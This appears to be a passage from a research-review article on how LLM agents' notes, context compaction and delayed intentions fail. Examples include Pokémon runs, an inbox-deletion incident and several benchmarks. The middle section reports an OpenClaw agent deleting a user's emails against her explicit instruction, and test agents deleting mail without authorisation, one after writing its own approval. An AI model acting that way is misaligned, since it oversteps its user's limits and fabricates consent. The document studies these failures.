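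Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports a different mistake at the same cave. Claude reappeared at a nearby Pokémon Center and wrongly believed that it had got through, so it deleted its notes on the cave, which were true and which it still needed.

Later models kept better notes. According to Anthropic figures that qingze relays, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files after 14,000 steps, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, including one on lessons from its own failures. Claude Opus 4.5, which played in late 2025, could usually repeat a route it had written down, but observers said a single false entry could still set it back by days. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a first-hand account of the later runs, describes Opus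 4.5 constantly making mistakes and writing them down in a mansion full of switches and barriers. The model spent 112,000 steps on that building.

Many of the delays had causes other than false notes. Opus 4.5 spent 50,000 steps in an office tower looking for a key card that was lying on the floor. Its vision was partly to blame, since it often failed to see the card or mistook it for a person. It was also convinced that objects on the floor were worthless. No other Claude model held this belief as strongly, so it probably came from the model rather than from a note.

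Near the end of the game, the player has to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6 could, but a viewer commenting on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says it tended to dismiss them as decoration, which was a failure of reasoning. The viewer also recalls a failure of memory, when Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like and did better on the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

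Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. According to the account, this was mostly because its vision was better and it could see the switches. Its notes also helped when it had to solve the boulder puzzles again. It still planned poorly and wasted time by leaving puzzles half done to try something elsewhere.

The harness had also changed. Opus 4.7 could zoom in, save screenshots and press more buttons in one step, but it no longer had a second Claude to help it. By luck, it also threw away an item that earlier models had used to escape from caves, losing their progress each time. All the models knew parts of the game from walkthroughs in their training data, and nobody seems to have run the older ones on the new harness. The runs are good examples of what a false note can do, but they can't show how much of the delay notes caused.

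### Experiments on stored errors

Researchers can measure the effect of a false note by removing it and changing nothing else. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is this machine playing?*. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task. They reset each agent's context every hour but kept its memory files. One agent falsely recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief from a copy of the agent's files. They gave the agent five one-hour attempts at building a tall tower with the original files and five with the edited copy. It built significantly taller towers with the edited copy.

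The researchers picked this agent because it had built badly, so the result shows that one false note can do harm, but not how common such notes are. Overall, the notes were useful. Experienced agents carried an average of 10.3 objects to the island's highest point when asked, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty files.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied how errors build up when an agent keeps rewriting its own lessons. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. When it updated its lessons after every puzzle, it solved only about half of them after ten rounds. When it drew its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to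 38.5% with it. The larger test is probably more reliable because it accounts for puzzles that the model solves only some of the time.

They then varied what the agent could see and change while updating its lessons. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps.

| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
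| Adds and deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and can't see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Comparing the second and fourth rows comes closest to measuring how an agent's guess becomes a premise for its later reasoning. In both, the agent only added lessons, but its accuracy was 20 points higher when it couldn't see its old lessons while writing new ones. Its earlier mistakes had evidently been affecting how it interpreted new evidence.

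Stronger models had the same problem. When a coding agent managed its own memory on these puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%, ten points below its score without memory.

An agent can also recreate an error after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this "error reproduction". A wrong rule shapes the agent's actions, the record of those actions stays in memory, and the agent later infers the same wrong rule from the record. The paper compares agents that stored the rules they inferred with agents that discarded each rule after using it for one task. On household tasks in a text simulation, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 26.7% of the time when it stored its rules and 54.7% when it discarded them. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 92.7%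 and 96.0% of the time, respectively. These results show that storing rules did harm, but the evidence that wrong rules reproduce themselves is only a correlation. Rules written after exposure to a harmful rule were more often harmful too.

Agents may also misdiagnose their own failures. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo attempting household tasks. The agent wrote a reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next. When told to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, it wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, even though it saw the correct instructions at the start of every attempt. Across the 16 tasks where the agent mostly repeated itself, none of its 121 reflections named the right object.

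Dixit and colleagues reran these 16 tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, which had taken seven and eight attempts with memory. The paper is inconsistent about the other 14, listing them as eventually solved in the original logs but also counting them as unsolved. The evidence against memory therefore comes from two tasks and an old model. GPT-4o mini, which is somewhat newer, named the right object every time.

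### Recording where a note came from

The office agent could have written, "Tuesday's email to the supplier bounced. The supplier may have closed, but I haven't checked." *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends storing each note's source, supporting evidence, confidence and history, and keeping observations separate from inferences. If the note records the bounce, the agent can consider other explanations for it in a later session.

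Such labels also help when a note comes from the model's training. While playing a newer Pokémon game, Claude Fable 5 predicted in its notes that its rival would choose a particular creature and challenge it to a fight, although qingze had told it to trust only the screen and its notes. The prediction was right, but a wrong one would have looked just as reliable in the notes.

The label has to survive when software shortens the note. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets or in labelled fields such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt 30% of the time with labelled fields and 14% with brackets, compared with 56% and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few systems compress notes this severely, so the doubt should survive more often in practice.

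The agent also has to act on the label. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon marked a false note as unverified. This cut wrong approvals from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen-2.5-72B. A direct instruction to distrust the note stopped the wrong approvals, but the models then referred every request to a person, even when the note was correct. Putting the doubt in the note's wording, as in "recorded but never verified", worked much better and prevented nearly all wrong approvals. It seems sensible to use both a labelled field, to survive compression, and doubtful wording, for the model to read.

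A system can also use a claim's source to decide whether to store it. Li and colleagues tested a rule that admitted a claim to shared memory only if it was labelled as coming from an authoritative source and nothing contradicted it. Agents then gave the false answer 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 47% under other policies that still let them answer most questions. But the rule let through false claims that were wrongly labelled as authoritative.

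An agent that records its reasons for a conclusion can more easily tell when to check that conclusion again. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent that did this was nearly as safe as one that checked everything, and it made 37% fewer checks. If the office agent's note lists the bounced email as the only evidence for its conclusion, a new message from the supplier is enough to overturn that conclusion.

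### Keeping the original record

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, raw records worked better than every kind of written lesson. An agent that has kept the bounced email can reread it and draw a different conclusion. But raw records keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to summarise them. They recommend summarising selectively and keeping the originals available.

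A second record can limit the harm from a false one. In *MemDoctor* (2026), planting a false value in an agent's memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points if the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 if other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

Raw records contain errors too, because they include what the agent did while it was mistaken. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that a driving agent that learned from its own past runs did worse than one whose stored runs had been corrected. Software can help by extracting what happened from the log. When Dixit and colleagues had a program list the failed actions, instead of leaving the agent to diagnose itself, 86% of the agent's reflections named the right object. The agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks, compared with two when it had no memory.

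### Testing a note before relying on it

Before the Fable 5 run, qingze tried a small model that wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It acted on the note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. Pressing a button once in open ground could have disproved the note. qingze then changed the prompt to tell the model that notes are "past guesses, not ground truth" and that it should test any note that it was stuck. Fable 5 played well with these instructions, but it is a far stronger model, so its success doesn't show that they helped.

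One of the island agents did test an old note, in which it had recorded as fact that a rock couldn't be placed on the ground. When it tried again from higher up, the rock stayed in place, and the agent then used it to reach the island's highest point. Kwon found that checking a second source can also catch a false note. When three models could check the false note about Alice against a reliable staff directory, they made every decision correctly without referring any to a person.

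The office agent could test the note "supplier has closed" with a phone call. Testing is riskier when a note records permission to act. If the agent has wrongly recorded that the user confirmed the deletion of his email, it can't safely check by deleting some and seeing whether he objects. It has to look for his confirmation or ask him.

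## Do a user's rules survive when the agent's context is summarised?

The office agent will look for the user's confirmation before deleting email only if the rule requiring it is still in the agent's context. If the user gave that rule in chat, a long session in the inbox can trigger compaction, and the rule then survives only if the summary includes it.

The agent is less likely to lose track of the renewal notice. Even if the summary left it out, the agent could come across a half-written draft, the supplier's last email or an unticked item on a to-do list, any of which would remind it of the job. A prohibition leaves no such reminders, because after the agent has obeyed it for three hours, the inbox looks the same as it would if nobody had made the rule.

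A model may also leave a user's rules out of its summary because it can continue the task without them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue. Without the rules, the model may do the task in a way the user has forbidden.

### An inbox in February 2026

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).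 During the deletions she ordered it to stop but couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents this as her account, and she allowed that something else might have contributed. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. The agent admitted breaking her instruction only after she asked it what had happened, so the admission doesn't show whether the rule was in its context at the time.

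Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and a working delete tool, and asked it to suggest deletions but not delete anything until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using the same prompt as OpenClaw. The researchers made 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, with messages such as "Keep going" that never authorised a deletion.

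No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. They did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had lost the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where it had kept the rule (8%). The 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries, so a few bad ones could account for much of the difference. At least one summary that lost the rule also misstated the task as deleting promotional email and spam.

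Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### Compaction in long technical tasks

Stronger models might write better summaries. Salle and colleagues tested four: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has 400,000. All of them ran in the same open-source harness, OpenCode, on parts of three benchmarks:

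- **PaperBench** asks an agent to write the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. The study used three papers.
- **ProgramBench** asks it to rebuild a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The study used two command-line tools for its main scores.
- **PostTrainBench** gives it ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a given test. The study used two models and three tests.

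The researchers first varied the threshold at which compaction starts, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, no model averaged more than two compactions per run. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, but its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. Gemini seldom filled enough of its context to need compaction, so its results are little evidence of how compaction affects it. PostTrainBench scores varied too much between runs to show whether the threshold had an effect.

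They then fixed the threshold at 160,000 tokens and compared five methods:

1. The model summarises its own work, as most harnesses have it do.
2. The harness also clears old tool results.
3. The harness saves the full history to a file before the model summarises, and the summary gives the file's location.
4. The harness removes older reasoning before the model summarises.
5. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

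No method did better than the ordinary summary. Removing reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using Haiku's summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss from either change.

If the full history is saved to a file, the agent can look up anything the summary omits. On PaperBench, this made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These are task scores, so they don't show whether the file helped the agents keep a user's rules. As with Hermes's searchable conversations, though, an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

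Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes, nobody gives new instructions, and the agent can reread its work from disk. A good score after many compactions is therefore weak evidence that the agent still has everything the user told it.

### Which instructions disappear

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating, which say that the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must produce original work. The rules appear only in the first message. OpenCode's summary prompt tells the model to include constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a lost rule is unlikely to return.

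| Model | Average rules missing, of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary stated. A person labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's judgements and mostly agreed with them. When the two disagreed, the person usually found more rules missing than the model did.

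Part of the rise in lost rules over time probably reflects which models were still producing summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run at the lowest threshold, so the figures for the twentieth or thirtieth summary must come mainly from the GPT models, which lost more rules from the start. About 69% of the rules survived the first summary, and about 36% remained after ten. If every rule had the same 69% chance of surviving each compaction, only about 3% would remain after ten (0.69¹⁰). The difference suggests that a model that states a rule in one summary tends to carry it into the next.

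Salle and colleagues studied instructions that users gave during real programming sessions, using 44 sessions from the SWE-chat collection that included a compaction. A model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when the compaction happened. The summaries kept 81% of them. They dropped only 6% of the requests for features, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Only 39 instructions concerned how to work, so that rate is imprecise, but a second model acting as judge found the same broad pattern.

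### Why another study found that only 17% survive

Wang and colleagues built a test called CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version), in which user rules survived compaction 17% of the time. They wrote 15 rules, such as "draft emails but don't send them" and "use metric measurements", and added one at a time to the start of a long history. Each history joined about 128 unrelated or loosely related chats, joined about seven agent tasks, or came from a single long research job. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still there.

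The 17% is an average over 24 combinations of compaction method and type of history, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% of the rules on average, ranging from 6.7% to 98% depending on the history and the prompt. The other methods, which included smaller models and two methods that don't write summaries, averaged about 6%. One of those two keeps only the last five turns, so it discards nearly any rule from the first turn.

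The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, whose models were probably better at summarising. The instructions were also about the task at hand, whereas a rule about metric units is unrelated to most of the chats in a joined history. More than a third of the SWE-chat instructions described features, and summaries rarely omit those.

Artificial histories can't fully explain these losses. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 rules that people wrote in real software requests, paired with the agent runs that dealt with them. No method tested on these rules kept more than 28.6% of them. The tests used the weaker methods and left out GPT-5.4-mini, so they probably understate what current commercial agents keep.

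Rules were more likely to survive if they appeared later in the history. With OpenClaw's summary prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Rules also survived more often in shorter histories, and some methods kept about 90% of them when the history was 10,000 tokens long. Summaries stay about the same length however long the history is, so a history ten times as long leaves about a tenth of the space for each part.

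Users can slightly improve the odds that a rule survives. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised one method's rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule more often helped up to about ten repetitions, and the benefit had levelled off by about thirty. The best time to repeat it would be just before compaction, but a user may not know when that will happen.

### Does the agent break the rules it loses?

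An agent may never break a rule that is missing from its summary, because the rule may not come up again or the agent may comply for other reasons. It may also break a rule that the summary includes, or break one before its context has been summarised.

On ProgramBench, 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs broke a rule, but 10 of them did so before their context was first summarised, so a summary dropping the rule can't explain those violations. Of the 21 GPT runs that broke a rule, only 1 did so before the first summary, and 15 did so after a summary that had dropped that rule. But the GPT models' summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so most violations would have followed such a summary even if dropping the rule had no effect.

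Salle and colleagues therefore compared how often agents broke a rule after a summary dropped it and after a summary kept it. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, but chance could easily produce either difference, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that losing a rule caused violations.

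The inbox experiment found a much larger gap, 37% against 8%, perhaps because its task leads directly to the forbidden action. An agent listing emails to delete, with a delete tool available, needs the rule at every step, whereas an agent rebuilding a file manager may have no use for the internet even if nothing forbids it.

A rule can also lose much of its effect while it is still in the context. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule. With agent histories as the context, the model chose the permitted answer 46% of the time without the rule and 65% when the rule was at the start of the full history. After the model summarised the history itself, using Anthropic's default prompt, the figure was 59%. It rose to 98% when the researchers placed the rule after the summary, just before the question. This suggests that the model could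 follow the rules almost perfectly, and that much of the loss came from the rule being far from the question rather than from summarisation.

### A limit on every summary

Some losses are unavoidable, however good the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats compaction as a message between two people. Alice has the whole conversation and sends Bob one message. Bob then has to answer a question from that message alone. Alice must write the message before she sees the question, just as a model must write its summary before the user makes the next request.

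The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that works. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length, for any set of possible questions and any tolerated error rate. Known results about such messages therefore apply to summaries.

Suppose the user names N senders, out of U in the address book, whose email the agent must never delete. To answer correctly about every sender, the summary needs at least

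log₂ C(U, N) ≥ N × log₂(U / N) bits

C(U, N) is the number of ways to choose N senders from U, and the summary has to be different for each possible choice. For 200 protected senders out of 10,000, the right-hand side is 200 × log₂ 50, or about 1,130 bits. No summary shorter than that can be right about every sender for every possible list. This limit applies to a single compaction, and later ones can't restore what the first discarded.

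The researchers also tested a real system by giving Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and having Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. They specified in the prompt that later questions would only be about whether a given address was on the list. Working from the summaries, the model got 51% to 56% of the questions wrong over three trials, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it still had the full list in its context. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for this kind of question, would have got about a third wrong in the same space. The summaries described the kinds of address on the list, which did little to help the model recognise a particular address.

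This limit doesn't explain the loss of a short rule. "Delete no email until the user confirms" takes about ten tokens. In CONPACT, models' summaries of 100,000-token histories averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens, which was enough room to include the rule.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Telling the model to include every rule helped considerably, but most rules still disappeared. Wang and colleagues added this instruction to Anthropic's default prompt and tested it on the joined chats, the hardest of their histories. The share of rules kept rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

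A harness can instead keep the rules unchanged when it summarises the context. The simplest way is to keep the user's first message word for word, which would have preserved all three ProgramBench rules while taking up little of the context. This wouldn't have helped Yue because, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she gave her instruction while the agent was already archiving email from other accounts. Her agent afterwards wrote the rule into its memory file, where compaction would not affect it.

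To catch rules that arrive later, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting rule into a separate register. The harness added the register after each summary. The register captured 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history. With the register, agents chose the permitted answer 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. The model took at most 13 seconds to read all the user messages in a 100,000-token history.

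Those rules were unusually easy to recognise, because each began with "For the rest of this session". People often leave that out, as Yue did, and a model could have read Yue's instruction as part of a single request. The register was also weakest on rules about actions, which are the kind the office agent needs. It captured 83% of them in the joined chats. It stores a one-sentence restatement with a short quotation from the user, so the restatement could still omit a condition. Saving the user's whole sentence would be safer and would use only a few more tokens.

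The agent answered the test questions immediately after reading the register. In a real session, it may read tens of thousands of tokens of email before it has a chance to delete anything, and by then the rule is far back in the context again. The harness could repeat the register periodically, which should help if distance is the problem. In the inbox experiment, though, agents deleted email in 13 of 100 continuations after reading the rule in full, so a user who can't accept a single deletion also needs the software to block the delete tool.

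The register has no step for removing a rule. If the user writes on Thursday that the office agent may now delete the newsletters, the small model might classify this as a one-off request and leave it out of the register. After the next compaction, the agent would have the original ban and perhaps no record of the permission. The harness would need to save the later message with the rule it changes, and date both, so that the agent could see that the user had confirmed and for which emails.

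## Does an agent carry out a written intention when its moment comes?

On Friday the office agent is halfway through answering a customer's complaint. Its context still contains the note to send the renewal notice that day unless the supplier withdraws. If asked what it had to do on Friday, the agent would probably answer correctly. But nobody asks, so it has to switch from the complaint to the renewal without being prompted.

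Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right later moment. An agent that intends to send a notice about a supplier renewal, for example, has to recognize when the time has come while it is busy with something else. It has to check for a withdrawal, which may be in a mailbox it has no other reason to open. If the user moves the renewal to Monday, the agent has to follow the new plan. It also shouldn't send the notice on Wednesday just because someone mentions the supplier, or send it twice.

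*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared recall with action in the same conversations. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi and later says he has arrived. The assistant should then remind him about the cello. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about facts like this, it answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest.

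### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests delayed action over seven simulated days, using a format adapted from a psychological test for people. At each of the 80 steps, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ordinary activities to continue with. It also sees a menu of other actions and can select any that are due.

The week contains 81 scored tasks. Some are due when something happens, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast, and others at a set time, such as sending an email at 11:50. The menu mixes pending tasks with lures, which are plausible actions that nobody asked for. At one breakfast, the only correct choice is the antibiotic, but the menu also lists finishing a form, picking up a grocery bag and cleaning a mug.

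The scenes leave out much of what the agent needs to know, which it can look up in 11 hidden channels, including a clock, an email inbox, a calendar and a parcel tracker. The cue for 42 of the tasks is in the scene, while 24 tasks require checking the clock and 15 require checking one of the other channels. Seven tasks carry over to a later day. Eleven messages reschedule, replace or cancel a task planned earlier. Before using the week, Liu and Gabriel confirmed that a program could complete every task on time by checking every necessary channel.

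PM-Bench is easier than office work in two ways. Its menu describes each pending task, so the agent only has to recognise a task and decide whether it is due. The harness also requires a decision at every step, whereas an office agent with no session running on Friday would never make that decision.

The main score, Set-F1, combines correct actions (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed actions (FN):

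Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If an agent takes three actions that are due and two that are not, and misses one that is due, it scores (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 2 + 1) = 6/9, or about 0.67. An agent that never acts scores zero, and one that selects actions indiscriminately loses points for false alarms. An action taken one step late counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

### What a to-do list changed

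Liu and Gabriel tested eight models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three Qwen3 models), each in eight setups. In one setup, the agent kept a to-do list of pending tasks with their times or cues, and rewrote it at every step. The harness kept the list in the agent's context, so this setup tested whether the agent could use a note without also testing whether it could find one.

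In other setups, the agent could choose to receive periodic reminders to check the hidden channels, or the harness sent them every 30 or 60 simulated minutes. Another setup used three helper agents to suggest what to check and do, and a coordinator to make the final decision. The last two setups replaced the coordinator with a vote among the helpers, using the same evidence.

The table shows correct actions out of 648, or 81 for each of the eight models. These counts follow from the pooled scores and false alarms that Liu and Gabriel report.

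| Setup | Mean Set-F1 | Correct actions | False alarms | Success on tasks carried across days | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 358 | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 358 | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 398 | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 378 | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 394 | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |
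| Helpers with a coordinator | 45.2% | 274 | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| Majority vote | 37.2% | 309 | 655 | 17.9% | 38.9% |
| Unanimous vote | 35.3% | 229 | 279 | 16.1% | 23.6% |

The to-do list raised the mean score from 60.0% to 62.8%. Agents completed 358 due actions both with and without the list, so the improvement came only from a drop in false alarms (actions taken at the wrong time), from 199 to 134.

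Agents with the list did worse on tasks carried from one day to another, succeeding in 21 of 56 attempts (37.5%), compared with 25 of 56 (44.6%) without it. A difference of four could be due to chance or to the list's design. The list held at most five items, while an average day had 11 or 12 tasks. The agent was instructed to keep the most urgent ones, so it would often drop tasks for the next day first.

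The agent also had to identify each task by its number in the menu, and PM-Bench reshuffled those numbers every day. So a note about "task_7" on Monday could refer to a different action on Tuesday, unless the note included enough detail for the agent to recognise the original task. A longer list with plain descriptions might have worked better, but Liu and Gabriel didn't test one.

Two models scored lower with the list, and they were the two that had scored best without any aid. Mistral Large fell from 75.3% to 66.7%, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 78.9% to 74.8%. Mistral Small gained the most, rising from 52.6% to 63.4%. Perhaps a model that can already keep track of the week loses information when it has to reduce its plans to five lines. Each model ran only once in each setup, though, so small differences mean little.

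### Conditions that are out of view

The list did almost nothing for tasks whose cues were hidden. Without any aid, agents completed about 79% of the tasks with a cue in the scene, 46% of those that required checking the clock, and only 4 of the 120 that required checking another channel. With the list, they completed 80%, 45% and 2 of 120. A list can include "finish the form when the portal posts it", but the agent still has to open the portal. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the library channel, the only place where the cue appeared.

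Agents without aids made only 106 checks in 640 steps. The reminders encouraged them to check more often, without revealing what the channels contained. With optional reminders, agents completed 12 of the 120 tasks that depended on channels other than the clock. With a reminder every 30 minutes, they completed 19, but their false alarms rose to 489. The reminders seem to have prompted agents to act as well as to check.

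The helper agents checked the channels 1,661 times, but their coordinator completed only 6 of the 120 tasks. After checking, an agent still has to decide what the information means for each pending task.

Optional reminders had the highest mean score, but much of the gain came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven models averaged 62.6% with no aid, 64.1% with optional reminders and 65.0% with the to-do list. Since the 71.9% comes from a single run, it is weak evidence that optional reminders are better than the to-do list.

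The paper's abstract also gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the results that figure is the mean for all eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats 65.1% as the best published score. Its own system scored 82.9% with another model, which is about 18 points above 65.1% but only about 4 points above the best earlier result.

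### When a search brings up the note too early

An agent with a retrieval store doesn't see all its intentions at once. Zhao and Wu tested six retrieval designs on PM-Bench with the model DeepSeek-Chat. The model scored 67.7% from the conversation alone and between 46.5% and 58.3% with a store. With simple similarity search, its false alarms rose from 5 to 46 over the week.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that similar stores helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 52% without memory and between 61% and 66% with four retrieval systems. The two teams used different models and their own versions of some systems, and they may have given the agent different amounts of past conversation when it had no store. Together, the results don't show whether retrieval generally helps or harms delayed action.

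A case described by Bei and colleagues shows how retrieval can cause a false alarm. The agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. When related matters came up before then, two memory systems retrieved the note and proposed calling immediately. After the user cancelled the call, one of them proposed it again. Similarly, if someone mentioned the supplier on Wednesday, the agent could retrieve the renewal note and send the notice two days early.

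PM-Bench is less informative about repeated actions because it removes a task from the menu once the agent has completed it. In an office, the agent could still send another notice. Bei and colleagues found that false alarms increased when their own system no longer retired one-time intentions after acting on them.

### Missed actions and false alarms

An agent can miss fewer actions by acting whenever something might be due, but it will then act wrongly more often. TriggerBench measures both kinds of error. In some of its conversations, the assistant should give a reminder. In others, the user has already dealt with the problem, for example by restoring a security setting, and the assistant should not mention it. A third group adds an unrelated request to the message that should prompt the reminder.

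| Model | Gives a needed reminder | Gives it despite another request | Stays silent when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 93% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |

GPT-5.2 gave nearly every needed reminder but also gave one in more than half of the cases where it should have stayed silent. GPT-4o was much better at staying silent but missed far more reminders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with strong reasoning may simply learn to remind people all the time. The two GPT-5.2 results count against this as a full explanation, because more reasoning raised its success with a competing request from 65% to 92% while its rate of needless reminders hardly changed.

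Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, found a similar trade-off with unstated intentions. Their test describes 200 events in a person's daily life. For example, the person might run out of oat milk and later pass a grocery shop, at which point the assistant should mention the milk. On average, more than 100 other events separate two such moments. GPT-5.4, reading every event, caught 77% of these intentions but spoke up in 24% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. GPT-4.1 caught 49% and spoke up wrongly in 5%.

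Searching for relevant events made GPT-5.4 speak up less often but also made it much less useful. With a standard similarity search, it spoke up wrongly in only 6% of cases, but it caught just 20% of the intentions. The search found the event behind the intention 21% of the time. The text of that event has little in common with the text of the moment when it matters, as with the pollen allergy and the spring picnic.

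How an agent should balance the two errors depends on what each one costs. If p is the probability that an action is due, m is the cost of missing it and a is the cost of taking it wrongly, the agent should act when

p × m > (1 − p) × a

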